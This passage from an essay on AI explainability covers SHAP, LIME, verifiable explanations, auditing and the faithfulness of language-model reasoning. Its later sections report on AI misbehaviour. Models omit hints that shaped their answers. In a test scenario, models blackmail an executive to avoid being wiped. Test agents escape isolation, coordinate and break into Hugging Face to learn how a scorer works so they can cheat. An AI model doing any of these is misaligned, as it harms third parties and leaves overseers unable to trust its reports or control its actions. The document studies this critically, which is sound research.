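Ruling out a few odd functions isn't enough either. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if the functions that remain are, as a set, less complex than before. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is a set's ability to fit random noise. To calculate it, draw n cases at random, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the function in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The complexity is the average match over all draws and tosses:

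R = average of [ highest value, over all f in the set, of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ × f(xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a case and σᵢ is its label. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because coin tosses agree with that function as often as they disagree. A set that can match any labels has the highest possible complexity. If an explanation leaves the complexity unchanged, the remaining functions can fit arbitrary labels on other cases just as well as the larger set could.

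What our applicant can learn from her SHAP values therefore depends on what she already knows. Suppose she knows that the refusal score is a plain weighted sum and that the baseline is all zeros. Her score of 0.7 and her attributions of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 then determine the whole formula, 0.1 + 0.3 × L + 0.3 × D. If the formula might also multiply inputs together, many other formulas fit the same numbers, including the one the lender uses. If she wrongly believes that the formula is a plain weighted sum, she will infer a precise but false formula.

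Günther and colleagues apply their definition to several methods, including anchors. An anchor is a rule that covers the case in question, such as "late payment and debt above $8,000", along with the share of matching cases that get the same decision. Some results involve decision trees, which reach an output through a series of threshold questions. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any path to an output.

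| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | linear functions; functions with bounded gradients and bounded curvature |
| SHAP | trees of any depth; sums of such trees, one per input | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | trees of any depth |
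| A counterfactual case, not necessarily the nearest | trees of any depth; all continuous functions | trees of limited depth; functions with a bounded rate of change, if the user also learns the score at that case |
| The nearest counterfactual case | | trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

Gradients fail on large classes of functions because the slope at one point gives no information about nearby points unless something limits how fast slopes can change. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with functions that closely follow a straight line but have tiny, steep ripples. The slope at any point is the slope of a ripple, so it can't be used to infer the direction of the line.

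SHAP's failure is more surprising, because SHAP takes account of the model's outputs across much of the input space. But an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with hers. If debt is recorded in dollars and cents, few other applicants owe exactly what she does, and a deep enough tree can treat those few differently from everyone else. SHAP fails even when the model is a sum of deep trees, one per input. It correctly recovers each input's contribution in that case, but knowing what a debt of $10,000 contributes doesn't tell us what $10,001 would contribute, which could be completely different.

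The explanations that work on large classes of functions all describe a region. An anchor without exceptions covers everyone who matches its rule. For example, if "late payment and high debt" is such an anchor for refusal, the loan system refuses everyone with both. The nearest counterfactual guarantees that no closer case has a different outcome, but practical software usually finds a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. Over functions with bounded gradients, a gradient that is uninformative on its own can become informative if the developer attests that gradients change only slowly within a stated distance of the case.

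Günther and colleagues reject the objection that it is unfair to expect a local explanation to reveal the rest of the function when it is only supposed to account for one decision. They reply that the methods themselves evaluate the function at other points, and that a framework for judging explanations can't treat each one in isolation. The applicant has a simpler reason to agree with them, because when she asks whether a smaller debt would have helped, she is asking about the function's output at another point.

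Günther and colleagues' results are weaker than they sound in other respects. They acknowledge that their definition doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals, so a method could count as informative while revealing almost nothing. This makes the negative results more significant than the positive ones. But the negative results concern very large classes of functions, and a trained network may belong to a much narrower one. Günther and colleagues point out that image classifiers with low curvature can be highly accurate, so a function can meet their conditions and still be complex. The user needs someone to establish and disclose that the function meets those conditions. Without that disclosure, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods are appropriate for high-risk uses under the European Union's AI Act.

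### Are post-hoc explanations rationalisations?

In 2019, before either of these theorems, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She objected that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and can be "misleading and often wrong".

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, turn the point about approximation into a dilemma. If a simple surrogate were completely faithful to a complex model, the model would no longer be a black box, since people could read the surrogate instead. If the surrogate isn't completely faithful, its explanations are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The dilemma leaves out surrogates with a known error. For example, the equal-weight surrogate for the refusal score is wrong by 0.15 for every kind of applicant, as anyone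 who can run both models can check. Afroogh and colleagues would prefer experts to verify a system's outputs rather than explain them. Verification could establish whether refusing our applicant was a mistake, but not why the system refused.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design". They argue that the explanations are neither unique nor sincere and come after the fact, so they often fail to guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgements of blame. A Canadian bill from 2022 would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction", which Babic and Cohen think post-hoc explanations often don't provide. They recommend interpretable models where these are suitable, and accept that such models are sometimes less accurate.

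Many current systems can't be replaced with an interpretable model. Leonelli points out that Rudin wrote when developers could still choose between an interpretable model and a black box, and that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes letting a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, do the reasoning. The language model would only turn documents into values for those variables and put the result into words. Leonelli acknowledges that translating text into variables is an unsolved problem. If the language model misread an applicant's file, people could still inspect the reasoning, but it could start from false information.

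Oh defends post-hoc methods by first noting that scientists learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they didn't attract one another, yet it explains a good deal about how real gases behave. Oh argues that a simplified explanation can likewise be true within limits, if its users state those limits and test what follows from the explanation. Oh calls this "bounded factivity". Scientists learn from the explanation together with the model's behaviour, expert knowledge and experiments.

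The main example is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Researchers have traditionally focused on beta cells, which make insulin. Post-hoc explanations suggested that the best network relied more on other cells and on nerve structures, and they also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the tissue directly and found that the clusters of hormone-producing cells were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

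This is a good answer to the claim that approximations can't produce knowledge, but the knowledge here is about the pancreas. Once the researchers had measured the distances, their finding no longer depended on whether the explanations had described the network correctly. A wrong explanation could have prompted the same measurement. The applicant, however, wants to know about the lender's system, and the explanation is her only evidence.

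Oh also argues that interpretable models are approximations, since they simplify the world just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies a model. The comparison works for scientists who want to understand the world, but less well for people affected by a decision. An interpretable model that is wrong about who repays loans is still the rule the lender applied, so an applicant can read it and object. If a surrogate is wrong about the lender's model, the applicant may object to a rule the lender didn't use.

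Oh's defence does help with the narrower question of whether an imperfect explanation can still teach the applicant something about the system. The equal-weight surrogate correctly implies that her short history has no effect on her refusal score, but it also implies that clearing her debt would lower the score by 0.3, when the real figure is 0.6. Someone has to run the original system to find out which of these implications is correct. Oh admits that the paper doesn't turn "bounded" into measurable criteria. Günther and colleagues' guarantee about how fast an explanation can change near a case is one candidate for such a criterion.

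Babic and Cohen's complaint about timing seems their weakest. If the lender reruns its system a week later without the late payment, the result is accurate as long as the system hasn't changed. The lack of uniqueness is a serious problem when an explanation leaves out the question it answers, but much less serious when it states its baseline and its foil. Oh's paper doesn't help much with the question of sincerity, because it covers only accessible models used in science and sets ethical obligations aside. LIME can't be insincere in the way a person can, because it has no reasons of its own to hide. But a lender that prints LIME's output under the heading "reasons for our decision" makes a claim that LIME alone can't support.

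## Can an explanation be verified?

Suppose the lender runs LIME on our applicant's refusal, prints the result under "reasons for our decision", and adds that the explanation is verified. It could mean any of four things:

- the lender really ran LIME, with the settings it states, on the model that refused her
- a logical statement about the model, such as "it refuses everyone with a late payment and high debt", is true
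- someone without access to the model would have noticed if the explanation were false
- the explanation gives the reason why the system refused her

Conclusive evidence for one of these claims can leave another completely open.

### Proving that the lender ran the method

A LIME result can be checked by running LIME again, but this requires access to the model, which lenders usually keep secret. A lender with a secret model can explain a fairer model than the one that refused the applicant, or try many settings and report the most convenient result. In the loan example, LIME's coefficient for the late payment was 0.3 or 0.4, depending on how the lender weighted the variants.

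*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) prevents both tricks with two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a string computed from secret data. It doesn't reveal the data, but nobody can later produce different data that match it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The lender first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, and either commits to LIME's settings in the same way or publishes them. Each decision then comes with an explanation and a proof that LIME gives this explanation for the committed model. The applicant's software can check the proof without seeing the model.

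The proof has to cover every step of LIME. If the lender could choose the random variants of the applicant's case, it could steer the result. To prevent this, the lender commits to one random number in advance, the applicant sends another, and a hash function generates the variants from the sum of the two numbers. The proof then shows that the committed model gives the stated output for each variant and that the lender weighted the variants correctly.

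The last step is to fit the linear model. Finding the best fit inside a proof would be slow, so the lender finds a fit separately and proves that it is nearly the best. This kind of problem has a companion called its dual, and any valid solution to the dual gives a value that no fit can get below:

error of the reported fit − lowest possible error ≤ error of the reported fit − value of the dual solution

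If the reported fit has an error of 0.52, including LIME's penalty for large coefficients, and the dual solution gives a lower bound of 0.51, the fit's error is within 0.01 of the lowest possible.

Yadav and colleagues tested the protocol on three datasets with 14 to 23 inputs, two of them about credit. For neural networks with two layers of 16 units, a server with 64 processors needed at most about 1.5 minutes to generate a proof. Checking a proof took at most 0.12 seconds, and each proof was at most 13 kilobytes. When a case is clear-cut, the variants around it may all get the same decision, and LIME then can't show which inputs mattered. They therefore also tested a version that first finds a nearby case with a different decision and runs LIME there. Generating those proofs took nearly five minutes.

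A lender could accept this delay, but the networks were tiny. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system takes around 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with up to 13 billion parameters. Yadav and colleagues used 300 variants per explanation. At 15 minutes each, proving one explanation would take about three days, unless the prover could combine some of the work.

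Related research applies such proofs to the question of which training examples mattered. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves Shapley-type scores for training data. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) requires the checker to retrain some models herself, but how many depends on the accuracy she wants, not on the size of the dataset.

A LIME explanation can have a valid proof and still describe the model poorly. The classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME could pass, because LIME does give harmless explanations for them. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't stop a lender from training a model to produce innocuous explanations. They write that preventing this would require a further proof about how the lender trained the model.

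### Inputs that guarantee the decision

An abductive explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are. Every input in the set must be needed for that guarantee. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) takes the definition from a 2019 paper by Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues. For our applicant, L = 1 and D = 1 together guarantee refusal for either value of S. Neither L = 1 nor D = 1 is enough alone, so her only abductive explanation is "late payment and high debt".

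To find such a set, software fixes all the inputs at their actual values and then releases them one at a time. After each release, a solver either finds values for the released inputs that change the decision or proves that none exist. When the software releases the short history, no value changes the decision, so that input stays free. When it releases the late payment, the solver finds that the system would approve an applicant without one, so the software fixes that input again. The same happens with the debt, which leaves the late payment and the debt as the two inputs that together guarantee refusal.

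The order in which the software releases inputs can affect the result. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, and a second applicant has a bankruptcy, a late payment and high debt. His refusal has two abductive explanations, "bankruptcy" and "late payment and high debt". If the software releases the bankruptcy first, it ends up with the late payment and the debt. If it releases the late payment first, it ends up with the bankruptcy. It can safely release either the bankruptcy or the late payment, but not both, so it can't speed up the search by testing each input separately and releasing all those that pass.

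The search is computationally hard for random forests and neural networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) proposes reducing the work by starting the search on a much smaller stand-in network. The inputs it finds there already guarantee the original network's decision, but some may be unnecessary, and the software can remove those by refining the stand-in. FAME instead calculates a limit on how much each pixel of an image could reduce the winning answer's lead. If the lead is 2 and each of twenty pixels can reduce it by at most 0.08, the software can release all twenty together, because their combined effect is at most 1.6. These limits are cautious, so the guarantee is sound, but the explanation may keep pixels it doesn't need. An exact solver can then remove some of them.

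Boumazouza and colleagues compared this combination with an earlier method, VeriX+, on networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. The figures are averages per explanation:

| Network | VeriX+: inputs kept | VeriX+: seconds | FAME, then VeriX+: inputs kept | FAME, then VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 224 | 13.7 |
| digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 114 | 33.8 |
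| traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 9.3 |
| traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 138.1 |

The FAME paper describes its explanations as consistently smaller, but they were larger for one of the four networks. Its most complex test was on ResNet-2B, which classifies small colour photographs. The researchers believe nobody had produced formal explanations for such a complex architecture before, though ResNet-2B is still very small next to a language model.

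The guarantee is also much narrower than "whatever the other inputs are". It covers only images in which no pixel's value changes by more than 0.05 for the digits, or 0.01 for the traffic signs. A digit image has 784 pixels, so an explanation with 224 of them leaves 560 free to vary within that limit. Erasing those 560 might change the answer without contradicting the explanation. Within its limits, though, a formal explanation is attested over a region, as Günther and colleagues request, and it comes with a proof.

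Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva used formal explanations to criticise SHAP in a 2023 paper on the inadequacy of Shapley values. An input that belongs to no abductive explanation is irrelevant to the decision in a strict sense, yet SHAP can give it a nonzero score. For example, the original system doesn't refuse an applicant with high debt but no late payment. Her clean payment record guarantees this on its own, so her debt is irrelevant. If refusal counts as 1 and any other action as 0, and SHAP's baseline is the average over all eight kinds of applicant, the payment record gets −0.375 and the debt gets 0.125.

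The 0.125 is correct because learning only that she had high debt would raise the chance of refusal from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2, and SHAP counts that increase in half of the possible orders. But a reader would be wrong to infer from the positive score that the debt could have made a difference to this applicant. An abductive explanation would have shown that it could not.

### Checking explanations from outside

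A zero-knowledge proof requires the lender's cooperation, and a solver requires access to the model. Applicants might have neither, but they could pool their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyzes how much an auditor can learn from a random sample of cases with the decision and the explanation for each.

They treat an explanation as a simple rule together with a region in which it is supposed to hold. The auditor chooses a tolerance, for example 10%, and tries to estimate how many explanations have a rule that disagrees with the model on at least that share of the cases in their region. The difficulty depends on locality, λ, which is the share of the population inside the smallest region. For any auditor, there is some combination of model and explanations for which the estimate has at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong if the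 number of cases is no more than:

c / (ε × λ^(1 − kε))

Here ε is the larger of the two error margins allowed in the estimate, and c and k are constants. When ε is small, the number grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe an auditing procedure whose requirements grow at about the same rate, so an audit is feasible if the regions are large enough.

Small regions are a problem because an auditor can test a rule only on other cases inside its region. If the rule is that the lender refuses applicants with a late payment and high debt, and a quarter of all applicants fit that description, 100 letters provide about 25 tests. If a rule covers a range of debts, incomes and ages so narrow that only one applicant in a million fits, a million letters provide about one test.

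When a model has many inputs, an explanation may have to be limited to an extremely small region to be accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider data on three nested spheres, where the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. A linear rule can match the curved boundary between classes only over a short distance. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball-shaped region either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the cases in that region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, as in one of the credit datasets that Yadav and colleagues used, that share is less than one in a billion.

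The spheres are an artificial example. For real images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue from how published explanations look and don't measure locality. They write that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations". This is stronger than their results support, since they accept that anchor-type rules can be auditable for tabular data with few inputs. SHAP scores don't define a region or a rule, so SHAP falls outside their framework and leaves an auditor with even less to test.

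Their auditor also can't choose the cases. In the loan example, a regulator who could submit invented applications could check the rule about late payments and high debt with just one more run, changing the short credit history to a long one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that audits of complex models need a third party with this kind of additional access.

Access doesn't expose every kind of deception, because an explanation can be true and still be chosen to mislead. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 who is refused a loan. If the lender chooses the counterfactual that changes the fewest features, it tells her she would have got the loan if she were a man earning €3,000 more. If it measures distance on rescaled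 features instead, another counterfactual is slightly closer (1.025 versus 1.044), and it tells her she would have got the loan if she earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and were a year older. Both measures are respectable, so a lender that looks at the results before announcing its measure can hide the role of gender.

In their experiments, ordinary variation between ways of generating counterfactuals often affected the standard quality measures more than cherry-picking did, which made cherry-picking hard to detect even with full access to the procedure. They recommend standard procedures and reproducible results over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. A commitment like the one in ExpProof would help if it fixed the measure before the lender saw any applications.

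Cruder deception can sometimes be detected. In a replication of Slack and colleagues' attack, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that a measure called AXE always scored explanations naming the protected feature above those naming a harmless one.

An auditor also has to decide what to check. If she checks only the factors that an explanation mentions, omitting a factor protects it from scrutiny. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) recommends reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen independently of the explanation, which removes the incentive to omit factors without increasing the total number of checks. An auditor of the lender could, for example, rerun some cases with the applicant's gender changed, even if no letter had mentioned gender. In the paper's tests, five language models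 didn't reliably work out the incentives for themselves, but followed them once the researchers spelled them out.

### A verified explanation that isn't the reason

Some post-hoc explanations can be verified, although people often describe them as only interpretive. "LIME gives these coefficients for the committed model" and "late payment and high debt guarantee refusal" are precise claims, and for small models a computer can prove them. The common description is fair when an explanation doesn't state what it claims, as when a letter lists SHAP scores without a baseline. It is also fair for many explanations of complex models when outsiders see only decisions and letters.

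Such a proof can still miss the reason for the decision. Suppose the lender's program stops at the first rule that applies, and its first two rules are "refuse anyone with a past bankruptcy" and "refuse anyone with a late payment and high debt". The program refuses the applicant with the bankruptcy at the first rule, so it never checks his payments or his debt. The lender then tells him that it refused him for his late payment and high debt. It can prove that these two inputs guarantee refusal, and an auditor who tested every possible applicant would find no exception.

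If the lender swapped those two rules, every applicant would get the same decision, so no test of inputs and outputs can reveal their order. Someone would have to read the program or have a record of which rule it applied. With a neural network, reading the program yields only the weights, and it may not be clear what would count as the rule it applied.

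## Can a language model say why it acted?

Suppose the lender replaces its formulas with a language model. The model reads the applicant's file, writes a few paragraphs about her late payment, debt and credit history, and then writes "refuse". When she asks why, it writes another paragraph.

The paragraphs before the decision are a chain of thought. Each token the model produces depends on the text before it, so what it writes about her debt can change what it decides. The paragraph she gets afterwards is a self-explanation, an account of its own output that a model gives on request. The model writes it after the refusal, so the explanation can't have influenced that decision. Similarly, a "reason" field that an agent fills in for its own log after acting can't have influenced the action.

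The network performs billions of arithmetic operations for each token, and neither text is a record of them. When the model explains itself, it can draw on internal values it computed while reading the file, but its training mostly taught it to write explanations that people find sensible, not to report those values.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's Claude models added two numbers. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method is correct, but the network hadn't used it. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers models' self-explanations unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

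The case for trusting a chain of thought is stronger when the task is hard. A network can do only so much computation before it has to produce a token. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that a model facing a complex problem has to write down its goals and intermediate conclusions to use them later. Adding two small numbers doesn't require this, and refusing an applicant with three marks against her probably doesn't either, but carrying out a plan over several days might.

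### Planted hints

Researchers can add a known influence to a model's input and test whether the model reports it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for chains of thought in 2023. They asked a model questions with and without a cue that favoured a particular answer. If the cue makes that answer more common, it has influenced the model, and researchers can count how often the model's text mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Both teams found that models sometimes left out cues that had changed their answers.

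Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects a model's reasoning when the reasoning doesn't mention it. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice exam questions with a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more common. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

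They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the first sentence of that chain of thought, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The wrong answer usually became more common gradually as they pasted in more sentences. If the hint had produced one glaring error, the model would probably have corrected it once the hint was gone. The model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, 30% less frequently when it was given the hint.

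Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check, so a reader looking for a false sentence may not find one. Because they selected cases in which the hint had influenced the model without being mentioned, the experiment shows how this happens but doesn't measure how often.

Hint tests also work only when the hints change a model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that newer models fall for hints less and less, which leaves researchers with little to measure. It quotes Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that ignores a hint such as the professor's opinion is harder to mislead, but it may be no better at reporting what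 did influence it. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable, meaning that its reasoning text gives observers less help in detecting what it is doing.

### Rerunning the model from the middle of its reasoning

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same file could lead to a refusal on one run and a referral on the next, with different reasons each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* criticises existing tests of faithfulness for treating a single run as definitive.

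Macar and colleagues use the randomness to measure each sentence's effect. Suppose the lender's model writes "Her short history is a serious concern" and later refuses. To test that sentence, we cut the text just before it and let the model continue 100 times. Some continuations start with a similar sentence, and others start differently. If the model refuses 90% of the time with the sentence and 89% without it, the sentence made almost no difference. Attribution over a trajectory scores the text the model wrote, while resampling compares that text with what the model could have written at the same point.

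To compare the two sets of outcomes, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(a) × ln [ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here a runs over the possible actions, p(a) is the probability of action a when the original sentence is replaced with one that has a different meaning, and q(a) is its probability with the original sentence. If the two distributions are identical, D is 0. If replacing a sentence cuts refusals from 60% to 30%, and the model refers everyone else, D is 0.3 × ln(0.5) + 0.7 × ln(1.75), or about 0.18.

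After an idea is removed, a model may express it again a few sentences later, which would hide the effect of removing it. Macar and colleagues therefore resample whenever similar content reappears, and count how many interventions it takes to keep the idea out. They calculate the divergence using only runs in which the idea never returns.

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a scenario devised by Anthropic researchers. An AI system with access to a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In some runs, models blackmail him. Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models, and resampled 100 times from every sentence.

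Some of these chains of thought contained sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them produced a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If two actions had been equally likely, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect, though anyone reading one transcript would naturally take the sentence about survival as the motive.

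Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about survival are more rationalisations than causes, though they call this a null finding and don't claim it is definitive. They are right to be cautious, because the experiment varied the sentences but not the threat. Every run began with emails announcing that the system would be wiped. A model could react to those emails without writing anything about survival, and testing for that would require changing the emails.

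Resampling also avoids a problem with editing the reasoning by hand, which might lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the reasoning text doesn't matter. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into a model's reasoning that might deter blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten, or copied from other models or other runs, had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated blackmail. About a quarter of the handwritten or copied sentences had no visible effect even on the text around them, compared with 11% of the resampled ones.

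Their experiment on job applications is closer to our loan example. Qwen3-8B read résumés for an IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. Versions of each résumé differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested a gender and ethnicity. Models almost never mention gender or ethnicity in such reasoning. For eight prompts on which the model's answers varied, the researchers generated 500 chains of thought per version and grouped the sentences by meaning. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among those that pushed the model most strongly towards rejection.

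How often the influential sentences appeared depended on the name. In the comparison between Black women and white men, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. This suggests that a stated reason can be respectable and actually affect the decision, while a name the model never mentions affects whether the model gives that reason. A single transcript wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't show what the model would have written about the same résumé under another name.

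### Do self-explanations help predict what a model will do?

An explanation that a model writes after acting can't have changed the action, so researchers can't learn what caused the action by removing sentences from the explanation. But they can test what the explanation implies about other cases. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks a model to propose an edit to the input that would change its answer, then checks whether the edit does so. It separately measures how small the edit is and how much it overlaps with the evidence human annotators marked as relevant, because a model can describe its own behaviour correctly and still rely on something no person would.

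Mayne and colleagues test ordinary explanations. A model reads a short description, for example of a patient who may have heart disease, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Another model, the predictor, sees the description, the answer and a similar case that differs in at most two features. It predicts how the original model will answer the similar case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

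gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor gets 70% right without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. An explanation that misleads the predictor lowers the score. Suppose the lender's model refuses people for a late payment combined with high debt, but its explanation gives our applicant's short history as the reason. A predictor who believes this will expect another refusal for someone with the same late payment and short history but little debt, and will be wrong.

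The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in raw accuracy. The average gain was 6.0% on the moral dilemmas and 42.8% on diabetes. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they replaced the explanations with chains of thought.

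No explanation could have achieved a gain of 100%, because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain for two of them by running each question many times. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose actual gain was 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whose actual gain was 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall from 100% for each model.

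Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve, which contradicts that principle.

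Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models were hiding social bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the similar case differed in education or occupation, but not if it differed in race, sex or age. The researchers conclude that most of the unfaithfulness came from the models' difficulty in describing the decision. They add that these models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that it isn't known how the results would apply to models that do.

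### A narrator who saw only the decision

An explanation can help with prediction without reporting what happened inside the model. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) discusses this problem for language models that explain people's decisions. Wang distinguishes predicting a choice, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. An explanation needs evidence that it tracks whatever generated or shaped the choice. Prediction and a plausible rationale are not enough, because one program could predict the choice and pass it to a second program that sees only the outcome and invents reasons.

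People do something similar. Wang cites an experiment in which researchers secretly switched participants' choices, and the participants gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made. Some defend language models on the grounds that human self-reports are no better, but Wang replies that psychologists don't take those reports at face value either.

Under Wang's proposed standard, researchers should specify what the explanation is supposed to be right about, show that a weaker rival such as the narrator would fail their test, choose evidence that suits the specific claim, and limit their conclusion to the kind of case they tested. Wang's example is a model that predicts how people choose between gambles and attributes their choices to loss aversion, a tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A narrator with some knowledge of psychology could give the same explanation. A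 better test would describe the gambles differently, so that gains look like losses, or use gambles where loss aversion and a general dislike of risk predict different choices.

By analogy, the standard also applies to models that explain their own decisions, and it should be easier to meet there because researchers can rerun a model with one thing changed. Mayne and colleagues' study includes something close to a test of a model's own explanations against an outsider's. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question but had no access to the original model's computation.

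| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from an outsider's | Outsider's gain as a share of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, and the differences are statistically reliable. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But an outsider achieves about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the explanations' usefulness doesn't depend on such knowledge. The outsider's explanations may still be roughly true. Models trained on similar text may use similar criteria, so one model's honest account of its own answer could also roughly describe how the other reached its answer.

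The remaining tenth has more than one possible source. The explaining model may have access to its earlier computation, or to a chain of thought that the outsider didn't have. The Gemma models don't write one, and their advantage was the smallest. The advantage may also come simply from the explaining model having the same tendencies as the model that answered. We could test this with a fresh copy of the model that is given only the question and the answer. If the copy's explanations were just as useful, shared tendencies would explain the advantage without any access to the earlier computation or chain of thought.

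Mayne and colleagues go too far when they conclude that self-explanations contain information "not derivable from a model's input-output behavior", because the outsider knew only the original model's answer to one question. Someone who could run the original model on many questions would know far more about its behaviour, and could look up its answers to the similar cases.

Their study meets a good part of Wang's standard. It examines how a model responds to similar cases, uses evidence suited to that question, and finds that explanations from another source do measurably worse. This suggests that self-explanations carry some information about a model's decision criteria, at least for yes-or-no questions where the model has no incentive to mislead. It doesn't establish that any particular explanation is correct, including the only one an applicant receives.

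### Inferring a motive from transcripts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought.

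The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and collect a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the specified way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

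Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents' situation supports this. They had little need to steal the answers, the more obvious motive, because they had already found another way to work out their flags. But they believed, incorrectly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they hadn't obtained through the specified weakness, so information about the scorer might help them get away with cheating.

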